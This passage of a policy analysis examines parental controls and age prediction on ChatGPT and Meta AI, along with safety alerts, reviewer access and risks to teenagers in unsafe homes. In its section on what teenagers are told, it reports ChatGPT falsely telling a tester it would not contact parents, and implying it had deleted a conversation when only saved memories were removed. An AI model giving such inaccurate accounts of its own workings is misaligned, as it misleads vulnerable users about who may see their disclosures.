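Topic summaries let parents monitor every supervised teenager every week, whether or not anything is wrong, while an alert should reach only the parents of teenagers whose messages raise a serious concern. In the invented group of 100, the parents of 35 teenagers who had asked about headaches or acne would see Health and Well-being listed, and some of those teenagers would have to explain it. Showing teenagers the same list at least means the monitoring isn't secret, but it doesn't give them a say in what appears.

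Misunderstandings can also do harm. The topic Relationships covers eight sub-topics, including friendships, couples and self-identity. A father who opens it after his son has asked how to get on with a cousin might conclude that the boy is questioning his sexuality, which could be dangerous in a hostile home. The same vagueness would help a boy who had asked about his sexuality, since he could say he had been asking about a friend. Showing only the main topic would keep that protection and make the first boy's father less likely to make that mistake.

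According to Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking*, advocacy groups such as Fairplay say the feature makes parents, rather than the platform, responsible for safety. Meta says its AI won't engage with teenagers on suicide, eating disorders or sexual conversations, which weakens the criticism somewhat, but the summaries don't let parents check whether those protections work. If Meta AI gave a girl dangerous advice about dieting, her parents would see at most a broad topic and nothing about the reply.

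Android Central also tells parents that if a teenager raises self-harm or an eating disorder, "that topic will appear" on their dashboard. Meta's help page lists neither as a topic or sub-topic, so a parent would more likely see "Health and Well-being". A parent who expects an explicit warning could overlook that label.

### Full transcripts

A transcript would show most of what a topic leaves out. The mother would know that Friday's message was about her daughter and Wednesday's was about Shakespeare. But she would also learn about the friend's depression. The friend never agreed to that, and may have told the daughter on the condition that no adult found out.

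Transcripts also take a long time to read. A teenager who sends 30 messages a day produces 210 a week, with a reply to each. Most parents would soon start skimming or want software to pick out the worrying parts, which would bring back the problem of false alarms.

A parent can read her son's ChatGPT history without a special product if she knows his password or picks up his unlocked phone. OpenAI's privacy rule limits only what the linked account shows her. Whether she should read his chats depends largely on his age. Reading an eight-year-old's chats with him is ordinary supervision, but secretly reading a 16-year-old's is much closer to reading his diary.

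### Whether summaries help

Independent tests of topic summaries are hard to find. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested alerts on ChatGPT, which doesn't offer topic summaries. Meta's launch post and help page don't give figures on how often the topics are right or how many parents look at them. Meta says its supervision tools are proving helpful and cites growing enrolment among American teenagers, but enrolment doesn't measure whether the tools help families.

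A researcher could test the labels fairly easily by linking a test account to a parent's, sending Meta AI 200 questions on known subjects over several weeks, and comparing those subjects with the topics that appeared. It would be harder to test whether the summaries help families. Some supervising parents would need to have the insights tab and others not, and a researcher would then ask parents and teenagers in both groups a few months later whether they had talked about AI and how those conversations had gone. Meta could have done this during its gradual release, when supervising parents in only some countries had the tab.

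## How parental controls and age prediction fit together

A linked parent can see or change anything on ChatGPT only if OpenAI treats the account as a teenager's. If the boy in the earlier example says he is 19 when he signs up, OpenAI will treat him as a teenager only if its age prediction software identifies him as one. The software runs without any action from parents, so its mistakes also affect families who have never opened the parental controls.

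### How OpenAI predicts a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026 and said the European Union would follow within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. A later OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about.

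Most of these signs are weak on their own. A user who asks about algebra at four in the afternoon could be a 15-year-old, a maths teacher or a father helping with homework. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gives each input, or how confident it must be that a user is under 18 before it changes the account. The trade site Biometric Update complained in *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* that OpenAI's announcement wasn't very specific. The site classes the software as age inference, which guesses age from behaviour, and distinguishes it from age estimation, which uses evidence such as a face or an email address.

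OpenAI says it applies the teen defaults when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. This makes sense because an adult mistakenly placed in the teen version will notice the restrictions and can prove their age, whereas a teenager in the adult version has little reason to complain about the error.

OpenAI can't be applying this rule literally, though. A new account has almost no history, yet someone who signs up as a 19-year-old starts in the adult version. At least at first, the company must therefore rely heavily on the stated age, which is the easiest input for a teenager to fake.

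Predictions can change as an account builds up history. If a new prediction suggests that an adult account belongs to someone under 18, OpenAI moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens, emails the user and prompts them in ChatGPT to verify their age. The account stays active in the meantime.

An adult mistakenly placed in the teen version can open Settings, then Account, then Age, and choose "Verify age". Persona, an outside company, then asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were getting stuck in teen mode and worried that correcting the mistake would invade their privacy.

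OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age. This spares adults further monitoring of that kind, but it also makes Persona's verification mistakes hard to correct. If a 17-year-old passed as 18 in a selfie, his later messages about school would not trigger a new prediction.

Meta also looks for teenagers who claim to be adults and places them under its default protections. In Australia, where Meta has to enforce a minimum age, it recently blocked more than 750,000 accounts of under-16s, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). A user there whom Meta wrongly judges to be under 16 can lose the whole account, while an adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager loses some features until they verify their age.

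### How often the predictions are wrong

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an error rate for its age prediction. The only figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarised in March 2026. At times, the system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which would be about 12 million of the roughly 100 million people under 18 who use ChatGPT each week. The report concerned a planned erotic chat mode for adults, which OpenAI had by then postponed indefinitely. OpenAI replied that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

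The press summaries don't make clear whether OpenAI's 12% is a share of all minors or only of those who registered as adults. Suppose that 850 of every 1,000 teenagers give their true age and 150 register as adults. If age prediction finds only 30 of those 150, it misses 120 teenagers, which is 12% of the whole group. The system would then look fairly accurate overall while missing four out of five of the teenagers it is meant to find. If the 12% covers only those who registered as adults, the system finds nearly nine out of ten of them.

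The error rate for adults matters too, because adult users far outnumber teenagers. OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users in September 2026. If about 900 million are adults, wrongly flagging 1% of them would put nine million in the teen version. OpenAI could identify more teenagers by acting on weaker evidence, but it would also restrict more adults.

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects minors from conversation alone, in Chinese chats where nobody states an age. It combines weak clues, such as a school timetable and a parent's curfew, and checks that each clue is about the user rather than, say, the user's child. On 1,665 synthetic test conversations, it found 90% of the minors, and 94% of those it flagged were minors. The same language model given only a detailed prompt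 found 88%, with more false alarms. The task is also hard for people. Fifty adults who read a set of 40 conversations, weighted towards difficult cases, were right 73% of the time on average.

The 94% figure would be lower on a service like ChatGPT. Half the test conversations came from minors, and the system wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults. If only one user in ten were a minor, then at the same error rates nearly four in ten of the people flagged would be adults. Real adults might be easier to recognise, since Zhang and colleagues chose adult conversations that resembled those of teenagers. But synthetic chats are a poor guide to how real teenagers write, especially those trying to pass as older.

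Estimating age from speech is not a simple solution. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models on recordings of children under 13. Between 2.5% and 42.5% of the models' answers put a child over 13, and every model that gave answers mistook some children aged 5 to 11 for adults. During the research, one model was replaced by a successor that refused nearly every question about age, so a company relying on the old model would have lost its age check. These results don't measure ChatGPT's accuracy, because OpenAI doesn't list the sound of a user's voice among its age-prediction inputs.

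### The test of accounts registered as 19

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested age prediction on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camp, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission or a lift. Eventually they said outright that they were 13 and in middle school.

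ChatGPT never moved any of the accounts into ChatGPT for Teens or asked for proof of age, but its replies took the testers' age into account. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), an article by a member of the Institute's team, quotes one reply that began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing."

The model that writes ChatGPT's replies is evidently separate from the software that classifies accounts, and information a user gives one doesn't necessarily affect the other. For example, the model can correctly identify a user as 13 while the product still treats her as an adult. Stewart and colleagues therefore argue that outsiders should judge claims about age checks by testing the whole system, not just the model.

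Parents could be misled too. A father who sees ChatGPT say "at your age" to his daughter may assume that the teen defaults are on. He can check in the Age setting on her account, which shows whether OpenAI treats her as under 18.

A few accounts are enough to show that a user can say "I'm 13" repeatedly and stay in the adult version for days, but not how often this happens. OpenAI classifies accounts, not messages, so the test amounts to several trials, not 1,000. If there were five accounts and age prediction normally caught 88% of such accounts within a week, the chance of it missing all five would be about 1 in 40,000. If it caught 20%, the chance would be about one in three. The result is therefore strong evidence that the system is not both fast and accurate, but it is compatible with a system that catches a fifth of these teenagers in their first week, or none.

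Even that calculation assumes the accounts were independent, and they probably weren't. The same team ran them in the same area with similar material, so one unusual feature could have made all of them look adult. At least one was a paid account, and OpenAI might take payment as a sign of adulthood, though it doesn't say so. Real teenagers also leave evidence over months of use, including during school holidays and exam seasons, that testers can't reproduce in seven days.

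OpenAI hasn't said how long a prediction should take. Fowler argues that a week is a long time for a child to spend in the adult version, and that OpenAI should either identify teenagers much faster or check ages more strictly before letting anyone in. Faster identification seems feasible when users state their age. An adult might write "I'm 13" as a line in a story, so moving the account to the teen version at once could be a mistake, but OpenAI could ask the user to confirm their age after several such statements.

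A better test would get families' consent to follow real teenagers who had registered as adults, and check the Age setting weekly for several months. OpenAI could also publish the share of accounts it moves into the teen version after a week, a month and three months. Measuring how many teenagers it misses would be harder, because it doesn't know the true age of most people who never verify it.

### Four cases

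The protections a person gets on ChatGPT depend on whether OpenAI treats the account as a teenager's and whether a parent's account is linked to it.

| Case | Teen defaults | Parent's settings | Safety alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager recognised, parent linked | On | Yes | Yes, if the software and a reviewer identify a serious concern |
| Teenager recognised, no parent linked | On | None, though the teenager can set quiet hours and study hours | None |
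| Teenager registered as an adult and not recognised | Off | None | None |
| Adult treated as a teenager | On until the adult verifies their age | Normally none | Normally none |

The boy who said he was 19 is in the third row. He can also see advertisements, which OpenAI says it doesn't show to users it predicts are under 18. His mother may believe he is in the first row if he once showed her the teen version on another account.

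If age prediction later identifies him as a teen, he moves to the second row. OpenAI emails him about the change but doesn't notify his mother, because their accounts aren't linked and it doesn't know who she is. He now has the content filter and break reminders, but no one at home gets an alert if he writes about suicide.

If OpenAI wrongly decides that a linked teenager has turned 18, the link and the teen defaults both end, so he also drops from the first row to the third. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that the account holder will get about a week's notice and that a linked parent will be told too. A mother who knows that her son is 16 can use that week to persuade him to verify his age. If he verifies only after the change, they may have to link their accounts again.

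OpenAI could reasonably accept a parent's word here. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) counts parental control and consent as one of four approaches to establishing age online, alongside verification, estimation and inference. OpenAI has reason to be cautious because it can't be sure that a linked adult is a parent. But a parent who reports that a user is under 18 is asking for more protection, and an adult user could still verify their age. Pausing the change until the account holder proved their age would briefly delay an 18-year-old, while a 16-year-old can lose both the filter and the alerts under the current process.

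Age prediction reaches teenagers whose parents have never heard of parental controls, don't use ChatGPT or can't agree on who should link. It can change what ChatGPT says to these teenagers, but it can't give OpenAI an adult to contact. Linking accounts provides that contact, but only for families who set it up. The two measures complement each other, although a wrong age prediction can break a working link.

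### How many teenagers in crisis the alerts reach

Before a parent can get an alert, OpenAI must recognise the teenager, a parent must have linked to the account, and the crisis must trigger an alert. The share of teenagers in crisis whose parents are alerted is therefore the product of three numbers:

share recognised × share of those linked × share of their crises that trigger an alert

With invented values of 70%, 10% and 50%, the result is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.035, or 3.5%. Among 1,000 teenagers in crisis, OpenAI would recognise 700 as teenagers. Of these, 70 would have a linked parent, and 35 of those parents would get an alert. The parents of the other 965 teenagers would not get one. OpenAI would have taken 300 of these teenagers for adults, 630 would be in the teen version with no parent linked, and 35 would have a linked parent but the alert would have failed.

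| Change to the example | Parents alerted, per 1,000 teenagers in crisis |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| OpenAI recognises every teenager | 50 |
| Every crisis on a linked account triggers an alert | 70 |
| Every recognised teenager has a linked parent | 350 |

The number of alerts rises in proportion to each of the three shares, but some shares can grow more than others. Recognition can rise by less than half, alert sensitivity can double, and linking can rise tenfold. Linking therefore matters most as long as few families link their accounts.

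Better age prediction would probably add even fewer parent alerts than the table shows. The figure of 50 is based on one in ten of the newly recognised teenagers having a linked parent. But these teenagers registered as adults, and moving them into the teen version doesn't link them to a parent. If none of them linked, OpenAI would recognise all 1,000 teenagers, but the share linked would fall to 7% and the number of parents alerted would stay at 35. The 300 newly recognised teenagers would still get the teen defaults.

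Real values exist for only part of the formula. If the 12% figure still holds and covers all teenagers, OpenAI recognises 88% of them. It hasn't said how many have linked accounts, but take-up on Snapchat and Instagram suggests between 2% and just under 10%. The tests of alerts were too small and too disputed to show what share of crises trigger an alert. Even if every crisis did, the result would be between 1.8% and 8.8%. If half did, it would be between 0.9% and 4.4%.

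OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same rate applied to the 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT, that would be 150,000 teenagers a week. About 1,300 to 6,600 of their parents would get an alert at the lower sensitivity. These figures are rough, particularly because teenagers in crisis may be less likely than others to have accepted a link, which would reduce the number of alerts.

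In the invented example, the teen defaults reach 700 teenagers in crisis, 20 times as many as the alerts do. A default reply helps less than a parent coming into the room, but a small improvement to it affects far more teenagers.

### Compulsory links, strong defaults or age checks for everyone

The linking rate is the smallest number in the formula, so the obvious remedy is to require linking. Common Sense Media recommends that OpenAI either require a parental link to use ChatGPT or find some way to send notifications or resources for teenagers without one. In the example, requiring a link would raise the number of parents alerted from 35 to 350, if every recognised teenager complied.

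Many teenagers wouldn't accept a compulsory link. Those who don't want a parent involved can register as adults, and the Institute's test suggests that they could keep using the adult version for at least a week. Suppose half of the 700 recognised teenagers did this. OpenAI would alert 175 parents, five times as many as before, but 650 teenagers in crisis would be using the adult version instead of 300. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the alerts help and how well the default settings protect teenagers. A compulsory link would also shut out teenagers whose parents are absent, can't manage the process or refuse, and it could put some at risk from the parent who gets the alert.

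OpenAI tries to make the teen version safe enough that it doesn't depend on a parent, which O'Leary described as the aim when it launched. Ortutay noted that Meta takes a similar approach on Instagram. The default settings apply to every user the company recognises as a teenager. Because they don't require a parent's involvement, teenagers have no reason to lie about their age to avoid it, though some may still lie to escape the content limits.

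This approach works only as well as the defaults themselves. In the Institute's tests, ChatGPT became less likely to name a crisis hotline after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Even after an excellent reply, a frightened 14-year-old has to decide alone whether to act on it. Strong defaults are a good reason not to make linked accounts compulsory, but they don't replace an adult who knows something is wrong.

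Checking everyone's age would catch the teenagers whom age prediction misses. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to treat anyone who isn't verified as an adult as underage. OpenAI already applies its under-18 limits to people who use ChatGPT without signing in, so extending them to unverified accounts would mostly mean applying an existing policy to more people. But Common Sense Media also wants teenagers kept off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. Together, the two demands would shut out every unverified adult until then.

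The burden would fall mostly on adults. At ChatGPT's current size, hundreds of millions of people would have to show their face or an identity document to an outside company, or accept a version designed for teenagers. Lueks and colleagues list privacy invasions, security problems and exclusion among the main side effects of age checks, and point out that people have more incentive to get round a system they don't accept. Someone without a passport or driving licence might have to rely on a selfie, which a young-looking 19-year-old could fail.

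Universal age checks alone would do little for alerts. If they recognised every teenager and one in ten had a linked parent, the number of parents alerted would rise only from 35 to 50. But they would make a compulsory link much harder to escape. With universal checks, compulsory links and alerts that caught half of crises, OpenAI would alert the parents of 500 of the 1,000 teenagers. That best case requires every adult to give up some privacy and every teenager to have a parent who is willing to link and safe to tell.

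It is hard to justify making everyone verify their age while OpenAI still leaves accounts in the adult version after their users have said they are 13. OpenAI could start by asking those users to confirm their age, which would affect far fewer adults. It could also offer to link a parent's account in the email it already sends when age prediction moves someone into ChatGPT for Teens. Many teenagers would ignore the offer, but it would reach some whose parents don't know the controls exist, and it would take OpenAI almost no effort.

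## Who reads a teenager's conversations, and when telling a parent is unsafe

The mother in the earlier example can't read her son's chats through their linked accounts, but some people at OpenAI can. A teenager may care much more about privacy from a parent than privacy from the company, since he will never meet the reviewer. But the company's access makes alerts to parents possible, so he can't have both alerts and a chat that nobody else sees.

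In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) argued that conversations with AI should have legal protection like that for talks with a doctor or lawyer. He said OpenAI was building features to keep users' data private even from its employees, with exceptions for the most serious risks. For teenagers, though, he put safety ahead of privacy.

### Who at OpenAI can read a chat

Software checks the messages first. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to monitor anything users submit in order to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists some of the tools, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with known harmful ones. When the software flags a message, a trained person looks at it, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time.

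That post is mainly about violence, and OpenAI hasn't said whether the reviewers who decide on self-harm alerts see as much, though they probably need to. If the boy writes "I can't do this any more" at midnight, a reviewer who sees only that sentence can't tell whether he is suicidal or frustrated with his algebra. Earlier messages would help, but they might also mention a girl he likes or a friend's drug use.

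On a help page about consumer data, OpenAI gives four reasons why authorised staff and outside service providers may look at users' content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. The list doesn't mention safety alerts, so a teenager who read it wouldn't learn that someone might read his chats to decide whether to contact a parent. OpenAI says it logs all such access and limits it to people who need it. The same page asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed, but a teenager who followed that advice would avoid most of the conversations that alerts are meant to detect.

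Many of the conversations that reviewers read may never lead to an alert. In the earlier invented example, reviewers read 11,335 conversations in a week, and 9,621 of them led to no alert. In each of those cases, a stranger read something private and the parents weren't told. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the real numbers. It also hasn't said whether it tells teenagers that someone has read a chat, how long it keeps a conversation that a reviewer has dismissed, or whether reviewers read self-harm conversations on accounts with no linked parent.

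Deleting a chat doesn't always remove it from OpenAI's systems. The company normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but it can keep them longer for security, safety or legal reasons, with no general time limit. It can also keep chats it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. If the boy deletes his midnight conversation, he has no way to check whether a copy remains.

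OpenAI's position on contacting the authorities has shifted. In August 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Three weeks later, Altman promised an exception for teenagers in imminent danger whose parents couldn't be reached. In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI commits to notifying the police of an imminent and credible risk to others, but makes no such commitment about suicidal teenagers.

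The privacy policy permits much broader disclosure. It allows OpenAI to share personal data with authorities or other third parties to protect users' safety, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. Families can't find out how OpenAI usually applies this policy.

### Training, memory and advertising

OpenAI may use a teenager's conversations to train future models unless someone opts out. Common Sense Media found that the company doesn't distinguish between teenagers' and adults' data for this purpose. A deletion request affects only future training, so it can't remove what a model has already learned from a chat.

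According to OpenAI, linking accounts gives the parent control over whether the teen's chats are used for training, so a 16-year-old who objects must ask her father to switch the setting off. He may never have noticed it, and she may not want to explain why she cares. Letting either of them opt out would make more sense, because her opting out wouldn't weaken any safety protections.

OpenAI has described a filter that removes personal details such as names, addresses and phone numbers from data. Common Sense Media couldn't establish whether OpenAI applies it to users' chats, and it doesn't cover health or precise location. Even if the filter worked perfectly, the rest of a chat could still identify someone. For example, a girl who writes that her father is the only dentist in a small town has identified him without giving his name.

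Memory, personalised marketing, marketing measurement and personalised ads were all on in the Institute's teenage test accounts. The ad settings disappeared when the testers upgraded an account to a paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, Health, which can connect to Apple Health and medical records, is also on by default for eligible American teenagers. That default matters less because a teenager still has to connect each source and give permission.

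Despite the ad setting, OpenAI's help page about advertising says that it shows no ads to accounts it identifies as under 18, and its comparison of adult and teen protections says that ads are "not currently shown to teens in any tier." The Institute's testers looked for ads on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds and found none, but they often saw product recommendations with photos, prices and links to buy. A 13-year-old may not see much difference between these and ads, though the Institute doesn't say that anyone paid for them.

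Common Sense Media mainly objects that the promise isn't binding. It appears in help articles, while OpenAI's privacy and legal documents don't rule out advertising to teenagers. OpenAI could quickly change a help article, and the word "currently" leaves room for that. The criticism is fair, but it concerns what OpenAI could do later. The testers found no sign that it was breaking the promise. OpenAI could resolve the objection by adding one sentence to its privacy policy and turning off the ad settings for teenagers.

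The promise also covers only ads inside ChatGPT. OpenAI shares limited information with marketing partners, some through cookies, to promote its own products on other sites and measure the results. The company says it doesn't sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. Common Sense Media argues that the sharing with marketing partners may still count as selling under California law and wants OpenAI to rule it out for teenagers.

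OpenAI publishes no separate privacy policy for teenagers, so the Institute's affiliate, Common Sense Privacy, had to read more than 31 OpenAI policies to work out how the company protects their data. A parent is unlikely to read that many before accepting an invitation. On over a third of Common Sense Privacy's criteria, OpenAI's legal documents were unclear or made no commitment.

### When the parent is part of the danger

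Amara, the suicidal 14-year-old from the Institute's alert tests, has an abusive father. She tells ChatGPT that he calls her needy and a burden, and that no one else is there for her. Common Sense Media counts the missing alert on her accounts as a failure, but a working alert could have gone to her father, whom she fears.

If the linked parent was her father, he would have learned that his daughter might be suicidal, but not that she had described him as abusive. OpenAI advises parents who get an alert to ask about the teenager's immediate safety and listen without judgement. That is good advice for most parents, but an abusive father might instead search her phone and find everything she had written about him.

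Doing nothing would also be dangerous. Amara asks for a plan to end her life, and even an abusive parent may save her by taking her to hospital. The Institute built its personas to test when an alert arrives, so they can't show who should get it. Future tests could compare a version of Amara who has a safe father with one who has an abusive father, to see whether OpenAI's reviewers treat the two cases differently.

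Homes like hers are common enough that OpenAI should plan for them. *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Health Conditions and Risk Behaviors Among High School Students* (Swedo et al., 2024) analysed a 2023 national survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which about 32% of students said a parent or another adult at home had at some time physically hurt them. In a CDC survey from the first half of 2021, 11% said this had happened during the pandemic.

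The share is probably higher among teenagers in crisis, since Swedo and colleagues found that abuse and other childhood adversity were strongly associated with suicide attempts. If, for example, teenagers who have been hurt at home were twice as likely as others to be in crisis, they would make up about 20% of those in crisis starting from the 11% figure, or about 48% starting from the 32% figure.

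Neither result shows how many alerts would go to a dangerous parent. The adult who hurt the teenager may have moved out or may not have the linked account, and a teenager who fears a parent is less likely to accept a link. But a controlling parent can insist on a link, and if the teenager later ends it, OpenAI notifies that parent, which could itself put the teenager at risk.

A home can also be unsafe because the family rejects the teenager's sexual orientation. *Family Rejection as a Predictor of Negative Health Outcomes* (Ryan et al., 2009) surveyed 224 lesbian, gay and bisexual young adults. Those who reported strong rejection by their families during adolescence were 8.4 times as likely to have attempted suicide as those who reported little or none. The study was small and relied on memory, so it can't show how much of the difference the rejection caused. But it suggests that teenagers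 whose families reject them are more likely than others to send messages that might trigger an alert.

An alert names only the type of concern, so it wouldn't directly reveal a boy's sexuality. But his parents would ask what was wrong, and he would then have to lie or come out to them. Common Sense Media found ChatGPT's advice about coming out generally age-appropriate for teenagers. A boy could therefore get sensible help deciding when to tell his family, and then lose control of the timing when a message about wanting to die triggered an alert.

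An alert about violence can go to a parent who is both the intended victim and an abuser. Suppose a boy writes that he plans to stab the stepfather who beats him. OpenAI might ban the account and alert the linked parent, who could be the stepfather. A warning could save the stepfather's life, but it could also get the boy beaten again. The police or a child-protection agency would be better placed to protect both of them.

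### How professionals choose whom to tell

Doctors and therapists face the same conflict. In the United States, a parent can normally see a child's medical information, but the federal HIPAA privacy rule lets a clinician refuse to recognize a parent as the child's representative. She must reasonably believe that the parent has abused the child, or that recognizing the parent could endanger the child, and she must also judge that recognizing the parent isn't in the child's best interest. She doesn't need proof, but she has to make a judgement about that particular family.

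A teenager who cannot safely tell a parent can also turn to another adult. Every US state requires certain professionals, such as doctors and teachers, to report suspected child abuse to a child-protection agency or the police. Axios noted when the parental controls launched that the reporting rules for human therapists did not apply to ChatGPT. Under government guidance in England, professionals should discuss a concern with the parents before referring a child to social services, unless doing so could put the child at greater risk.

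In both countries, the normal practice is to tell the parents, but danger at home is a reason not to. OpenAI also normally tells parents, but it hasn't published an exception for unsafe homes. It promised at launch to share only the information that parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager, which limits what an alert contains but not who gets it. Its help page says only that it "may" notify a parent, so a reviewer might be free to hold an alert back, but the page doesn't mention danger at home.

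OpenAI can defend telling parents by default. If 80 of every 100 alerts went to parents who helped and 20 went to parents who made things worse, alerts would do more good than harm as long as the average harm was less than four times the average benefit. This supports having an alert system, but not relying on the average in every case. A reviewer who has just read that a girl's father beats her has specific evidence that alerting her parents could put her in danger.

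These invented figures show how much that knowledge could help. Suppose 1,000 teenagers write something that warrants an alert, and 200 of them have an unsafe parent. Half of those 200 say so in the conversation. Of the other 800, 2% also say their parent is unsafe, because they are exaggerating or want to stop the alert.

| What the teenager writes about home | Parent unsafe | Parent safe | Share with an unsafe parent |
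|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions danger | 100 | 16 | 86% |
| Doesn't mention it | 100 | 784 | 11% |

A reviewer who sent the first group's alerts to someone other than the parent would be right in about six out of seven cases. Alerts about the other 100 teenagers with unsafe parents would still go to those parents, because nothing in the teenagers' chats would show that their parents were unsafe.

If teenagers learned that mentioning abuse stopped an alert to their parents, more of them would mention it. A girl hiding an eating disorder could falsely write that her father hits her. This is a good reason to send the alert to another adult or a child-protection agency rather than cancel it. She would then have much less to gain by lying, and a teenager who really was being abused would get help.

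### Who else could be told

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature lets adults, but not teenagers, choose who hears about a crisis. OpenAI could let a teenager name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, when the accounts are linked, and let reviewers contact that person if a conversation suggested danger at home. This person wouldn't need any control over the teenager's settings.

A teenager might name someone worse than the parent, such as an older boyfriend. OpenAI could reduce that risk by asking the parent to approve the choice in advance, but an abusive parent could then reject anyone likely to believe the teenager. Naming a school counsellor avoids some of this problem because the school has already checked who they are, but counsellors are rarely available late at night.

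A teenager can already choose to link their account to the safer of two parents, but this doesn't help if an abusive parent insists on being the one linked.

A teenager can contact a crisis line without anyone's approval. A counsellor on the American 988 line can ask who is at home and whether it is safe to talk, which a reviewer reading a chat can't do. But the teenager has to make contact, and ChatGPT named a hotline less often after the August launch than before it. For a teenager like Amara, ChatGPT could at least recommend a crisis line and an adult outside the home, instead of giving general advice to tell a parent.

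Authorities have the power to protect a child from abuse, but OpenAI would often have little to tell them when reporting a suspected case. It might know only an account name, an approximate location and the teenager's side of the story. The authorities would then have to find the teenager, and a mistaken report could lead them to investigate a family that had done nothing wrong. It makes sense to report only when a teenager credibly describes serious harm.

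OpenAI could also ask the teenager before telling a parent. ChatGPT might say that someone is concerned about the conversation and that the linked parent may be told, then ask whether this would be unsafe. A reviewer would then have an answer to weigh, and the teenager would have some say in what happened. But the question would also warn a teenager determined to die, who could act before help came. OpenAI could skip the question when a reviewer thought the danger was immediate, but then the reviewer would know least about whether home was safe.

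### What teenagers are told about alerts

A teenager can give informed consent to linking accounts only if they understand what could trigger an alert and who would see what. OpenAI explains this on its help page for families. ChatGPT for Teens also shows five introductory pop-ups, and the one about wellbeing says that ChatGPT takes extra care with sensitive topics and may suggest a break. Going by Common Sense Media's description, none of the pop-ups mentions reviewers or alerts to parents.

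OpenAI's help page says teenagers can ask ChatGPT which controls apply to their account. But ChatGPT told the Institute's tester that it wouldn't contact the user's parents, even though alerts were on. That may be true of the model itself, but it misleads teenagers, who ask because they want to know whether their parents could find out.

This is worse than saying nothing, because a teenager who doesn't know about alerts may be cautious or look up the rules, while one who has asked directly and been reassured has no reason to do either. That answer might lead Amara to write about her father on an account linked to his. She would have accepted the link without agreeing to this disclosure, because ChatGPT had told her it wouldn't happen.

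The problem gets worse over time. A boy might accept his mother's invitation at 13 and not write about suicide until he is 16. By then he may have forgotten what he agreed to, and OpenAI has added two new types of alert since the controls launched. OpenAI could easily remind them both each year what the link does, which would give the teenager a chance to reconsider.

ChatGPT also gave a misleading impression of what it had deleted. A tester using a linked account for a 13-year-old described three days without sleep, voices and secret messages, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it all and tell no one. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it advised talking to an adult. Saved memories are separate from chats, and users can delete one without the other. A teenager could easily think the whole conversation was gone when ChatGPT had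 deleted only its notes about it.

OpenAI's *Updating model spec with teen protections* includes a commitment to "be transparent by setting clear expectations" with users under 18. It also calls for extra care when a teenager asks ChatGPT to keep a secret about unsafe behaviour. If ChatGPT falsely promises secrecy, it breaks the commitment to transparency and makes that extra care hard to provide.

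OpenAI could fix the false answers without changing how alerts work by giving the model access to whether an account is linked. ChatGPT could then explain that a trained person may read messages about suicide or self-harm, and that a parent may then be told the type of concern but not what the teenager wrote. Without that access, ChatGPT should say that it can't confirm whether a parent will be told and direct the teenager to the Parental controls menu. Some teenagers would then stop writing, but they would make that choice with accurate information.

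## Whether oversight makes teenagers less willing to talk

Suppose the boy in the earlier example knows that his mother may get a safety alert if he writes to ChatGPT about suicide. He might write anyway, but he might also play down how he feels, say nothing, or turn to a chatbot without alerts. If enough teenagers held back or switched chatbots, fewer of those in crisis would get help than if OpenAI had never offered alerts.

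For oversight to harm teenagers by making them less willing to talk, they have to know about the alerts, some have to change what they write because of them, and those who do have to end up worse off. Nobody seems to have tested this on a chatbot. *Current Landscape and Future Directions for Mental Health Conversational Agents for Youth*, a review of mental health chatbots for young people, found that only 4 of 39 studies dealt with privacy, confidentiality or safety. OpenAI could compare what teenagers write before and after they link their accounts, but doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. The best available evidence comes from interviews with teenagers who confide in chatbots, from doctors and clinics, and from research on how parents find things out.

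### Why some teenagers confide in a chatbot

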